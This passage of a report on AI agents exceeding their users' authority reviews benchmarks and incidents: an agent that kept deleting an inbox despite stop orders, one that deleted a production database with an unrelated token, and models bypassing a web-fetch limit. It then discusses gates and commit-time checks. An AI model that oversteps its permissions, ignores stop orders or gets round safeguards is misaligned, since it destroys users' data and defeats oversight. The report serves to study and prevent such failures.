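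The agent also often asked the user questions too late to prevent the first overstep. In 313 runs, it both overstepped and asked the user something. In 214 of those runs, it asked only after the first overstep.

The simulated user was also unusually helpful, because it was always available and never approved an unauthorised action. Real users may be busy, change their minds or approve a request without reading it. A better test would decide at random, for each run, whether the agent must ask before certain steps. Choosing those steps is part of designing escalation.

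### What the 19.2% means

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep. They built every task from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and put some pressure on the tested agent to do the same. Everyday requests probably lead to fewer oversteps. But the judge looked only for the actions listed in each contract, so the true rate on these tasks could be higher. Runs ended after about five minutes or 35 steps, so the results don't cover long assignments. Stronger models than the four tested are now available and may do better.

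One successful trial doesn't show that the next will succeed. The researchers repeated 30 tasks three times in every configuration. Agents completed the task without overstepping in 75.7% of individual runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be 0.757³, or about 43%. The failures therefore cluster in particular combinations. A company can find some of these combinations by repeating trials of its own tasks, but not all, since an agent that passes three times may still fail on the fourth.

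### Does it help to spell out the limits?

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that do more than the user asked. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to quickly tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products in the paper's illustration deleted the passwords.

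To test the effect of wording, the researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user consented to. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the agent overstepped in none of the runs with the paragraph and in 17.1% of those without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the paragraph and 15.8% without it.

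This result is weaker evidence for writing clearer instructions than it appears, because the researchers had picked the 76 scenarios by hand. When they also varied the phrasing, the files and the possible traps, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6, which could be chance. Spelling out the limits takes little effort and is worth doing, but it isn't reliable enough to protect the only copy of a file.

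The product made a larger difference. In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source product that by default asks before it continues. Across three models, OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, 74.8% compared with 69.9%, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

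Asking may not explain the gap, because the products also differ in their built-in instructions and tools. In AuthorizationBench, which used other models and tasks, agents in OpenHands overstepped almost as often (18.1%) as agents in Anthropic's harness (19.6%). The rates reported in the coding study are probably somewhat too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the scoring program had flagged were not oversteps. All of these errors came from one of the 24 scenario types.

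### What users complain about

Benchmarks contain only the failures their designers think of. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for others in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts (2.7%) that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

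Failures to respect the boundaries of the agent's autonomy made up 15.7% of the total:

| Type of failure | Reports | Share of all 6,623 |
|---|---|---|
| Working outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a serious step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassing a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acting outside its role, such as editing when asked to advise | 52 | 0.8% |
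| Giving other agents too much work or access | 42 | 0.6% |

In another 13.0%, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. Users complained much less often about too many questions than about too few, which suggests that many of them would accept more interruptions.

These percentages are shares of reported failures, not failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks went well without a post. People tend to write about unusual or damaging failures, and the largest communities discuss coding or running models at home. In a check against human labels, the language model was nearly always right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of them.

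The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, mostly software engineers and researchers, and showed each one descriptions of five failures. How often people had experienced a type of failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Of the 17 people asked about bypassed security controls, 5 had experienced this. Users also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, so a company can't count on users to catch an overstep in time.

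People may object to an overstep even when nothing goes wrong. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. Students regretted it when the agent acted without showing them the action first, even if they rated the result as successful. Demand for approval was strongest for emailing a professor, averaging 4.65 out of 5, because students could not take the email back. The sample is small and narrow, but the result supports safeguards for actions that are irreversible and visible to others, even when the stakes are moderate.

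### An inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". Yue recounts in posts quoted by Willison (2026) that the agent began rapidly deleting her email. She sent several messages from her phone ordering it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

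The same instruction had worked on Yue's small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent's software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new material. According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction to wait during compaction. This would explain why the deletions began, but not why the agent ignored her later orders to stop. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that the agent apologised afterwards and told her she had a right to be upset.

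Nothing outside the model checked whether Yue had approved each deletion. The task needed only permission to read, so a read-only login would have prevented the deletions no matter how much of the conversation the agent lost. If Yue had later wanted the agent to delete messages, a gate could have held each batch until she approved it. She also needed a stop button that cut off the agent's access directly, because a stop message works only if the agent obeys it.

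### A company's database

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database on 24 April 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, recounts that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test version of the service when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from a file unrelated to its task.

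PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The volume held the live data of the company's customers. The deletion took nine seconds and also made the recent backups unavailable. When people arrived to collect their cars, rental firms had no record of their bookings.

The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. When asked to explain the deletion, the model wrote that it had guessed only the test version would be affected, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. It shows that the model could recite the rules afterward, but it is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did.

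Two checks were missing. An authority check should have prevented a token for web addresses from being used to delete a volume. A check of the volume's current use could have revealed that it held live data and that deleting it would affect more than the test version.

Crane writes that the hosting company, Railway, offered no way to restrict a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the set-up process did not make this option obvious. Those options limit where a token works, but not necessarily what it can do there. Even if limited to the live environment, a token created to manage web addresses might still have been able to delete the live database. Only a token that could only manage web addresses, or a gate on deletions, would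 clearly have stopped the agent.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that Railway later recovered the data. Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions by software took effect immediately. Railway now applies the delay to both. This gives people time to notice and undo an unauthorised deletion, though it wouldn't prevent one.

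### Real websites

The third case comes from an AI developer's own tests and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its Claude models:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- getting around limits in the model's own tool for fetching web pages

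Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company reports that the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. It presents them as examples, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

The sites' owners had not consented to these actions, and Anthropic could not consent for them. The form case lacked a check that treats submitting information differently from reading a page. Such a check could have held the form for a person to approve. Testing on copies of websites on a closed network would have kept all four kinds of action away from real sites. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

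Unlike the others, the last item on the list involved a limit that already existed outside the model. It failed because there was a way around it, which violates the requirement that a reference monitor check every action. Moving a limit from the instructions into a tool is therefore not enough unless someone also tests whether the agent can reach the same result by another route.

### Better models or outside enforcement

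The main argument for relying on better-trained models is that many limits depend on what the user meant. In one AuthorizationBench task, a performer asked the agent to send some show dates to a booking agent. The agent added the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human annotator considered this an overstep, but the AI judge did not. A gate can check who receives a message, but it can't easily determine which details a user would want included. A well-trained model can also handle situations that no rule covers, and users don't have to set anything up.

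Evidence suggests that training helps. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's published tests of its Mythos Preview model, gives a failure rate of 0.8%, compared with 25.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test, where testers supplied the start of the model's output, Mythos Preview still behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, down from 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. On Reddit, the share of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% in 18 months. This evidence is weaker, since an increase in other complaints would also lower the share.

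Outside enforcement works even if the model forgets, misreads or ignores an instruction. AuthorizationBench can't measure its effectiveness, because the researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. The best direct evidence comes from the gates described earlier. Agents followed every written rule under Agent-C, and AgentCap stopped every tested attack on GPT-5.4 but also prevented some legitimate work. The incidents also support outside enforcement, since a read-only login would have saved Yue's inbox and a properly limited token would have saved PocketOS's database.

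But someone has to set these limits correctly, and PocketOS did not know how much its token allowed. Some outside checks also rely on judgement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a tool call if the model appears to be trying to escape a test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier can catch actions that no fixed rule covers, though it can miss some.

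An agent that acts often is likely to overstep a limit eventually, even if its failure rate is low. Suppose clinics 20 to 25 km away send the drone dispatcher five requests a day, and its 20 km limit exists only in its instructions. By the formula for clean records, the chance of at least one overstep in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of an overstep on each request. At 10.5%, the lowest rate in AuthorizationBench, the chance of at least one unauthorised flight on the first day is 43%. At Mythos Preview's 0.8%, it is 4% a day and 70% over 30 days. Neither test involved drones, so the real rates could be quite different, but a model would have to be extremely reliable to make an enforced limit unnecessary.

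The blood bank should therefore enforce every limit it can express as a number or a list, and leave the model to judge matters such as how to word a message to a clinic. The flight-control system should refuse any order from the dispatcher's login for a route over 20 km. The duty manager needs a separate login with a 25 km limit, stored where the dispatcher cannot read it. The dispatcher could then still propose the 24 km flight but not launch D3.

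## Keeping an approval valid until the action takes effect

An approval that was right when the gate gave it can be wrong by the time the action starts. Suppose the duty manager orders the 24 km flight, the crew finishes loading at 14:06, and a new forecast gives a steady headwind of 5 m/s. The pre-flight check will end at 14:09 and D3 will arrive at 14:29, so the gate approves the flight. But at 14:09 the wind meter shows 8 m/s. D3 would now arrive at about 14:32:30, and its battery would be too low for the round trip. The gate should refuse take-off, even though the order, the drone and the rules are the same as at 14:06.

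Software engineers call this gap between checking and acting *time-of-check to time-of-use*. MITRE's public list of software weaknesses classes it as a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two events happens first (*CWE-367*). *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, in which a program checks that a file is safe to open, then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a different file. Operating systems reduce this risk by combining the check and the use into one operation, or by keeping a reference to the file itself instead of its name.

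AI agents lengthen the gap between checking an action and carrying it out, because a model may take several seconds to reason or a person may take minutes to approve. Researchers have given this problem little attention. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found two that focused on it. The paper also describes a flaw, since fixed, in Anthropic's Claude Code. When a user opened an untrusted project, the program could run the project's code before the user had answered whether to trust it.

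### Three ways an approval can fail

| Failure | Drone example | What the gate must do at take-off |
|---|---|---|
| The facts changed | The wind rises from 5 to 8 m/s | Read the facts again |
| Someone withdrew the approval | The duty manager cancels the flight at 14:08 | Look up whether the order still stands |
| The action differs from the approved one | The dispatcher enters another clinic as the destination | Compare every field with the approved order |

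A check for one of these failures can miss the others. Reading the sensors again won't detect that the manager has cancelled the flight, because cancelling it doesn't change the wind or the battery. If the dispatcher enters the wrong clinic, the order can still be in force and every fact can still be current, so checking those can miss the mistake.

An approval is *stale* if the facts supporting it have changed since someone gave it. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which studies agents that operate computer screens, applies a similar test to actions. A stale action was valid on the screen the agent saw, but not on the screen it acted on. An action that was wrong from the start isn't stale, and repeating the same faulty check won't catch it.

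A log of approvals prevents these failures only if the gate checks it before acting. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that merges changes into a company's code. A person reviews each change in one system, but the agent holds the credential for merging, so it can merge a change without approval. The paper's solution is to give the credential only to a small program that compares the pending action with the approval record before merging.

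*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also limits each approval to a single use. If a company approves an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the old approval no longer works. The system marks an approval as used before it makes the payment, so a crash can't cause a second payment. After a crash, the company may have to check whether the first payment went through.

### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, combines these checks in a rule called *commit-time authorization*. To commit an action is to make its effect lasting, for example by saving a changed record or publishing code. At that moment, five conditions must hold:

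| Condition | Meaning | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An entitled person or system has approved this exact action and not withdrawn the approval | The duty manager's order still stands |
| Current facts | The facts behind the approval still hold | The wind is within the limit |
| Finished dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | D3 has passed its pre-flight check |
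| Exact match | The action is the one approved | D3 is carrying 1.8 kg to the right clinic |
| Permitted path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the task that led to the action | The delivery is still assigned to D3 |

All five must belong to the same *justification*, meaning one approval together with the evidence that supports it:

allow only if there is one justification for which every condition holds

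A weaker gate might test each condition separately and accept evidence from any approval. Santos-Grueiro shows how this goes wrong when an agent proposes to change the status of ticket 42. Approval 3, given when the ticket was at version 7, allows the change. An edit then moves the ticket to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8 and later withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

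| Evidence | Is the approval live? | Is it for the current version? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No, withdrawn | Yes | No |
| Parts of both | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 | No, but it passes the weaker gate |

The weaker gate allows the change even though no live approval covers version 8. To prevent this, every piece of evidence needs a label showing which justification it belongs to. If approval 4 were still live, it would be enough on its own, even though approval 3 is outdated.

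Santos-Grueiro's gate, CommitGate, works like this:

1. The agent submits the exact action and names the justifications it relies on. It cannot supply or alter the evidence.
2. A trusted program collects signed statements from the systems responsible for each fact, such as the approval service and the ticket database.
3. CommitGate checks the signatures and looks for one complete justification. If it finds none, it refuses the action and reports whether evidence was missing or no longer valid.
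4. The ticket database locks the record, checks the justification again and makes the change, all in one operation.

Step 4 is *atomic*, which means that no other change can happen between the check and the action. In tests on three small systems, a separate recheck just before the change let through 9 of 12 unauthorised actions, including all three in which the authority disappeared right after the recheck. The atomic check stopped all 12, and both methods allowed all 12 authorised actions.

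The extra work takes little time. CommitGate's initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a direct check of the same rules. It added less than a millisecond on average to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds.

Santos-Grueiro also gives a computer-checked proof that no protected change can happen without a complete justification. The proof assumes that every change goes through the final check and that the rules list every fact that matters.

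### When two systems hold the evidence

A lock on the ticket database can't stop someone from withdrawing an approval held in a separate service. Santos-Grueiro's solution is to reserve the permission. The approval service issues a permit that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires, and the database uses up the permit as it makes the change. If someone withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the action can still go ahead until the permit expires.

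A permit that expires sooner reduces this risk but can block good actions. In one test with 16 simultaneous requests, the typical delay between receiving a permit and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost no requests succeeded with permits that lasted 100 milliseconds. With ten-second permits, all of them succeeded when they changed different records. When they all tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because the first change gave the record a new version, a problem that longer permits could not fix.

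### Evidence from products and models

To find out whether these failures happen in real products, Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The developers have fixed all 17 flaws. In 12 cases, the approval didn't cover what the product did, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, Cursor hid some of a command's arguments when asking for approval. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it.

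Fixing most of these flaws therefore required checking that the executed action exactly matched the approved one; rechecking the facts would not have fixed them. The advisories, 13 of which concern OpenClaw, don't show how common such flaws are.

In a separate study, five models worked on 18 tasks such as updating records, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and supporting conditions still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agents received no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the runs in which a model completed the task without authority when no gate was in place:

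| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

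The numbers in the first column are high partly because of the study design, since an agent with no signal often could not discover the change. But the agents' ordinary tools could reveal 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT still completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authority, while Sonnet completed 9. The status tool mainly helped GPT, which looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet and none for Qwen.

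A notice worked well for the three stronger models, so a company should send one when it withdraws an approval. The company still needs the final check, because someone can withdraw an approval after the agent has read its last message.

Agents can continue their work after a refusal if they have a permitted fallback. In another test, GPT, Sonnet and Fable fixed software bugs and published the results. Without a check on the approval, they published to the live version in all 12 runs where permission had been withdrawn. The code passed its tests each time. With the check in place, no unauthorised code reached the live version. In 11 of 12 runs, the agents instead published to a test version, which their instructions named as a fallback and which they had separate permission to use.

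An agent can also make its own approval stale. All five models sometimes submitted two changes to a ticket together, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval. LangChain, a common framework for building agents, carried out both changes, while the gate refused the second.

The gate's rule in this test was stricter than some tasks required. It tied each approval to the whole ticket, so changes to fields the agent had not read also caused refusals. An approval should depend only on facts that could alter the decision. For the drone, those facts include the wind along the route but not every update to the weather report.

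### Authority epochs

Rechecking every fact behind an agent's authority can be slow when the facts are spread across many systems. In ACCA, the system for continuous authorisation that Shajari proposes, the gate instead compares a version number called an *authority epoch*. The number goes up whenever the agent's authority changes, and each approval records the number that applied when the gate gave it:

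carry out the action only if its approval epoch = the current epoch

For example, the gate approves a trading agent's order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which moves the epoch to 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the gate refuses it because its approval is from an earlier epoch. The agent can ask for a new approval under the lower limit. Nobody has to edit a policy or search the queue for affected orders.

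This method is simple but coarse. The gate refuses even a small order well within the new limit until the agent gets it approved again. The epoch also changes only when authority does, so if a stronger wind made D3's flight infeasible, the approval would still have the right epoch. Shajari allows for a second version number that covers the facts behind a particular authorisation, but the drone's gate could simply read the wind again.

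Shajari tested epochs in one domain, with a simulated broker. After the epoch moved from 1 to 2, the gate refused an order approved under epoch 1, and the order never reached the broker. In another test, the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluations had not covered. The agent's largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost permission to trade with real money. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its authority under epoch 3, so approvals from epoch 1 stayed invalid. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly left the epoch unchanged.

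These tests show that the mechanism works as designed in a small prototype. They don't cover a change that happens after the gate's check but before a real broker accepts the order. Shajari describes several places for the final check. They give different kinds of protection and don't form a single ranking, so the choice depends on what the action needs:

| Where the check happens | What can still go wrong |
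|---|---|
| When the gate accepts the request | The approval can become stale while the action waits |
| Just before a call to an outside system | It can become stale before that system accepts the action |
| Inside the outside system, as it accepts the action | The protection is only as good as that system's own rules |
| In the same transaction as the change | The check can't go stale first, but this works only if the authority and the record share one transaction |

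The last kind of check has to work when several requests arrive at once. *From Intent to Execution Grant* reports 100 trials in which 32 requests tried to use the same single-use grant simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it, and every trial ended in a permitted result. The grants were stored in one computer's memory, so these results don't show how a system spread over several computers would behave.

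### Shortening the gap

Agents often use tools and websites that offer no atomic check. The remaining option is to make the gap as short as possible.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this with TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They judged 56 of the tasks vulnerable because one tool call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged. They tried three defences with GPT-4o, a model that is now old:

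- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls, but it found only 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own plans and 14% in the agent's.
- Combining two tool calls into one removed the time the model spent thinking between them.

With all three defences, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. That is a difference of about three of the 66 tasks, which could be due to chance. The average gap between the check and the action fell much more clearly, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds. Combining the calls therefore seems more promising than asking the model to plan more carefully.

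Jiang and colleagues studied agents that use web browsers, where pages often change while a model is thinking. They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

- The layout changed. For example, a subscription pop-up covered the link that the agent was about to click.
- The data changed. A ticket price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy at up to $600.
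- Something expired, such as a one-time password.

Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three handled the layout changes but failed in the remaining nine. These three select a button by its identity on the page instead of its position on the screen, so a pop-up doesn't redirect their clicks. This doesn't help when the button is the same but the price has changed.

The researchers then added a recheck to one of the agents that had failed in every case. A monitor recorded changes to the page while the model was planning, and stopped the action if it found any. With the monitor, the agent failed in none of the 14 cases, with ten attempts at each. Instructing the agent to be careful about page changes made no difference.

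The recheck took less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the gap from about ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. But it can also falsely block the agent after a harmless change, such as a new advertisement. Even when it correctly stops an agent from submitting an expired password, the login remains incomplete.

The right fix depends on when the change happens. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) distinguishes three cases: the evidence reached the agent too late, the decision went out of date, or the screen changed after the agent had committed to its action. More frequent observation helps with late evidence, and a recheck catches an outdated decision. Handling a change after the recheck requires browser support. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click together with a condition, such as "only if this button has not moved", then check the condition and perform the click in a single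 step.

### Physical actions

The wind can change during a 20-minute flight, and it can't be locked the way a database locks a record for a few milliseconds. For physical actions, the gate therefore has to combine approvals that expire quickly, a recheck just before the action becomes irreversible, and planned points at which the action can still end safely.

How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the facts can use up the margin:

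longest validity = margin / fastest expected change

If D3 takes off at 14:09, it can meet its deadline in a headwind of up to about 6 m/s, so a measured wind of 5 m/s leaves a margin of 1 m/s. If the wind can rise by 1 m/s each minute, the approval should last one minute. The approval from 14:06 would then expire at 14:07, and D3 would need a new one before take-off.

No single approval period suits every system. *Approved Too Late* (2026) replayed decisions after the same delay in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. The share of decisions that came out differently ranged from 5.3% to 48.4%. The paper recommends giving every approval a rule for when it is still valid and a safe alternative for when it isn't.

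An expiry time doesn't protect against a sudden change, such as the manager cancelling the flight 30 seconds after the approval. The gate should therefore also check again at the last point where it can still deny the action, which *From Intent to Execution Grant* calls the *execution boundary*. For D3, this is just before take-off.

European drone rules use a similar two-step procedure in designated areas called U-space airspace. According to the text of Regulation 2021/664 on Lexaris, an operator must request authorisation before each flight, then ask the service provider to activate it when the drone is ready to start. The official version on EUR-Lex (2026) exempts some flights, including those of certain very light drones. Activation is a good time for the provider to check whether the airspace is still free, but the blood bank would still need to check the battery and the order itself.

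Some actions take effect in stages. A payment leaves the company's software, reaches the bank, and then appears in the accounts. Shajari notes that once an outside provider has irrevocably accepted an action, a later change of epoch can't prevent it. The company should therefore make its last check before the bank accepts the payment, even though a refund may repair the damage later.

A robot can often pause between steps. *ETA* (2026) requires the robot to observe the scene again after each action that changes the world, before it takes another action that depends on the first. If repeated attempts to observe fail, the robot stops. This is slower than running a whole plan at once, but it prevents the robot from taking a series of actions based on one old observation.

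A drone can't simply stop in the middle of a flight, because even hovering drains the battery. It needs *abort points*, stages at which it can still switch to a safe alternative. If D3 uses as much power carrying the blood back as it did on the way out, it can turn around in an 8 m/s wind and keep its battery reserve until it is about 22 km from the blood bank:

| Stage | What the gate rechecks | If a check fails |
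|---|---|---|
| Just before take-off | Wind, battery, manager's order, clinic's agreement | Stay at the blood bank |
| Up to about 22 km out | The same items | Return to the blood bank |
| Last 2 km | Whether the landing pad is free | Land at a nearby alternative site |
| Before the return flight | Wind and battery | Wait at the clinic and recharge |

The blood bank has to arrange the alternative site in advance, including permission to land there. If the clinic withdraws its agreement when D3 is 23 km out, there's no time to find another site and get its owner's consent.

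Withdrawing an approval therefore has a different effect once the drone is in the air. Before take-off, the gate can prevent the motors from starting. In flight, it has to trigger the safe alternative for that stage, because cutting the power would be more dangerous than the unauthorised flight.

The same applies if D3 loses contact with the gate. Shajari's rule for software is to deny or reauthorise an action if the enforcement point can't confirm that its information is recent enough. That works for a drone on the ground but not for one in flight, so the blood bank should load the abort points and their alternatives into D3 before take-off, so that D3 can follow them without a connection.

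## Combining the results and bringing in a person

The checks on D3's flight give mixed results. The load and the wind are within limits, but the battery may run short, the blood may arrive late, and the dispatcher has no authority to send a drone 24 km. The gate has to turn these results into one decision, and it has more options than yes and no:

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
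| Allow | Every required check passes | A 15 km flight in light wind with time to spare |
| Modify | A small change makes the action pass and still gives the principal what they want | Slowing a warehouse robot from 1.2 to 1.04 m/s |
| Block | The action fails and no permitted change or approval would fix it | A flight order with a forged signature |
| Fall back to a safe action | Something is already under way, so doing nothing is also risky | Turning a drone round when the wind rises |
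| Escalate | A person has the authority or knowledge that the gate lacks | A 24 km flight that the dispatcher may not order |

A modified action is a new action, so it has to go through every check again. A gate's changes can also defeat an action's purpose or evade a limit. Suppose an agent with a $10,000 limit proposes to pay a $12,000 invoice. Cutting the payment to $10,000 leaves the supplier underpaid, and splitting it into two payments of $6,000 evades the limit. A gate should therefore change only the fields that the principal allows it to change, such as a robot's speed or the choice of drone.

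Human approval cannot override physical limits. A manager can approve a longer flight but cannot make a drone lift more than its motors can carry. The gate should therefore repair what it can, block the proposal if it still violates a physical limit, and otherwise ask a person about any remaining problems.

### Hard limits and scores

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, proposes a protocol called Right-to-Act, in which one failed condition is enough to stop an action. Each required condition Cᵢ equals 1 if it holds for action a and 0 if it fails:

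allow a only if C₁(a) = C₂(a) = … = Cₙ(a) = 1

Otherwise the system defers the action, asks for information or escalates. Many systems instead add up weighted signals and compare the total with a threshold:

allow a if w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₘxₘ(a) ≥ θ

Here each signal x lies between 0 and 1, w is its weight and θ is the threshold. Suppose a gate scores the drone's load, battery, timing and authority with a weight of 0.25 each and a threshold of 0.7. A flight with perfect scores for the first three and no authority scores 0.75, so the gate approves it.

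Lavi gives the example of an online platform whose AI proposes to disable an account. The account has drawn repeated automated flags, it resembles known abusers, and the model is confident, so the total score passes the threshold. But nobody has checked the context, and the signals could come from a hacked device or a group of people filing false reports. Under Right-to-Act, the case goes to a person because that check is missing, however high the score is.

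Lavi proves that a weighted score can't in general enforce a required condition, because an action can fail that condition and make up the points elsewhere. The proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold by themselves. A designer can prevent this by making one weight so large that the rest always fall short. In the drone example, raising the threshold to 0.8 would stop any flight that scored zero on authority, but it would still pass a flight that scored 0.5 on battery, which is only enough charge for half the return trip. Lavi accepts that a score can guarantee the condition if it contains a hard limit, but then the condition may as well be written as a hard limit directly.

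The paper does not test a working system or settle how to choose the conditions, which is the difficult part. Each extra condition also blocks some good actions by mistake. If errors are independent, ten checks that each wrongly stop 2% of good actions will together stop about 18%. An organisation should therefore reserve hard limits for actual requirements, mainly those of physics, law and authority, where doing well on one does not make up for failing another.

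Scores can rank several plans that have all passed the checks, or identify which of the passed actions a person should review. They also suit evidence that is never certain, such as signs of fraud. A platform could require both a fraud score above a threshold and a completed check of the context.

### When an agent should ask

An agent working within its limits still has to judge when to consult its user. Pochampally's DelegationBench benchmark separates four responses: acting, asking for permission, requesting a missing fact, and refusing. An agent requests a fact when it asks "Which of the two files called final_report do you mean?" and asks for permission when it says "May I delete this permanently?" Tests that count both as "asking" can't show which kind of question a model fails to ask.

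The core of the benchmark is 48 pairs of scenarios, 12 for each of four features. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ in that feature only:

| What changes within the pair | Change in how often the ten models chose to act |
|---|---|
| The user asked for something narrower | Down 78 to 100 percentage points |
| The action can't be undone | Down 17 to 63 points |
| A mistake would cost more | Down 0 to 65 points |
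| Other people will see the result | Between down 17 and up 2 points |

The models were stricter about scope than the human annotators, whose votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. The figures in the middle two rows are rough because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else. The last row is worrying because, in the study of students using OpenClaw, the students wanted approval most for an email to a professor. A written rule about messages to other people would cover what these models mostly overlooked.

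Models also differ in which mistake they make. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 55% of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 20%. Sol held back in 19% of the cases where the annotators would have acted, and Flash-Lite in 29%. The three annotators were all computer science students, so these rates measure disagreement with their opinion rather than with a correct answer.

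A single agreement score can hide how rarely a system changes its decision between paired scenarios. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for risky words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with the annotators on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), compared with 46% to 71% for the models. A company choosing a model for its caution should test it on similar pairs built from the company's own actions.

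Clear rules helped a great deal. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. However, the cases were short and clear-cut, and agents have broken written rules during longer work, as PocketOS found. The result supports writing down when to ask, with a gate to enforce the rule where a mistake would be serious.

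The wording of the question also matters. Whenever an agent stopped to ask, it received the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." This reply led to the action for 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but it worked for only a third of questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer "now or tomorrow?". A gate should phrase each escalation as a specific action with its exact values and list any alternatives as separate choices.

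### The cost of asking too often

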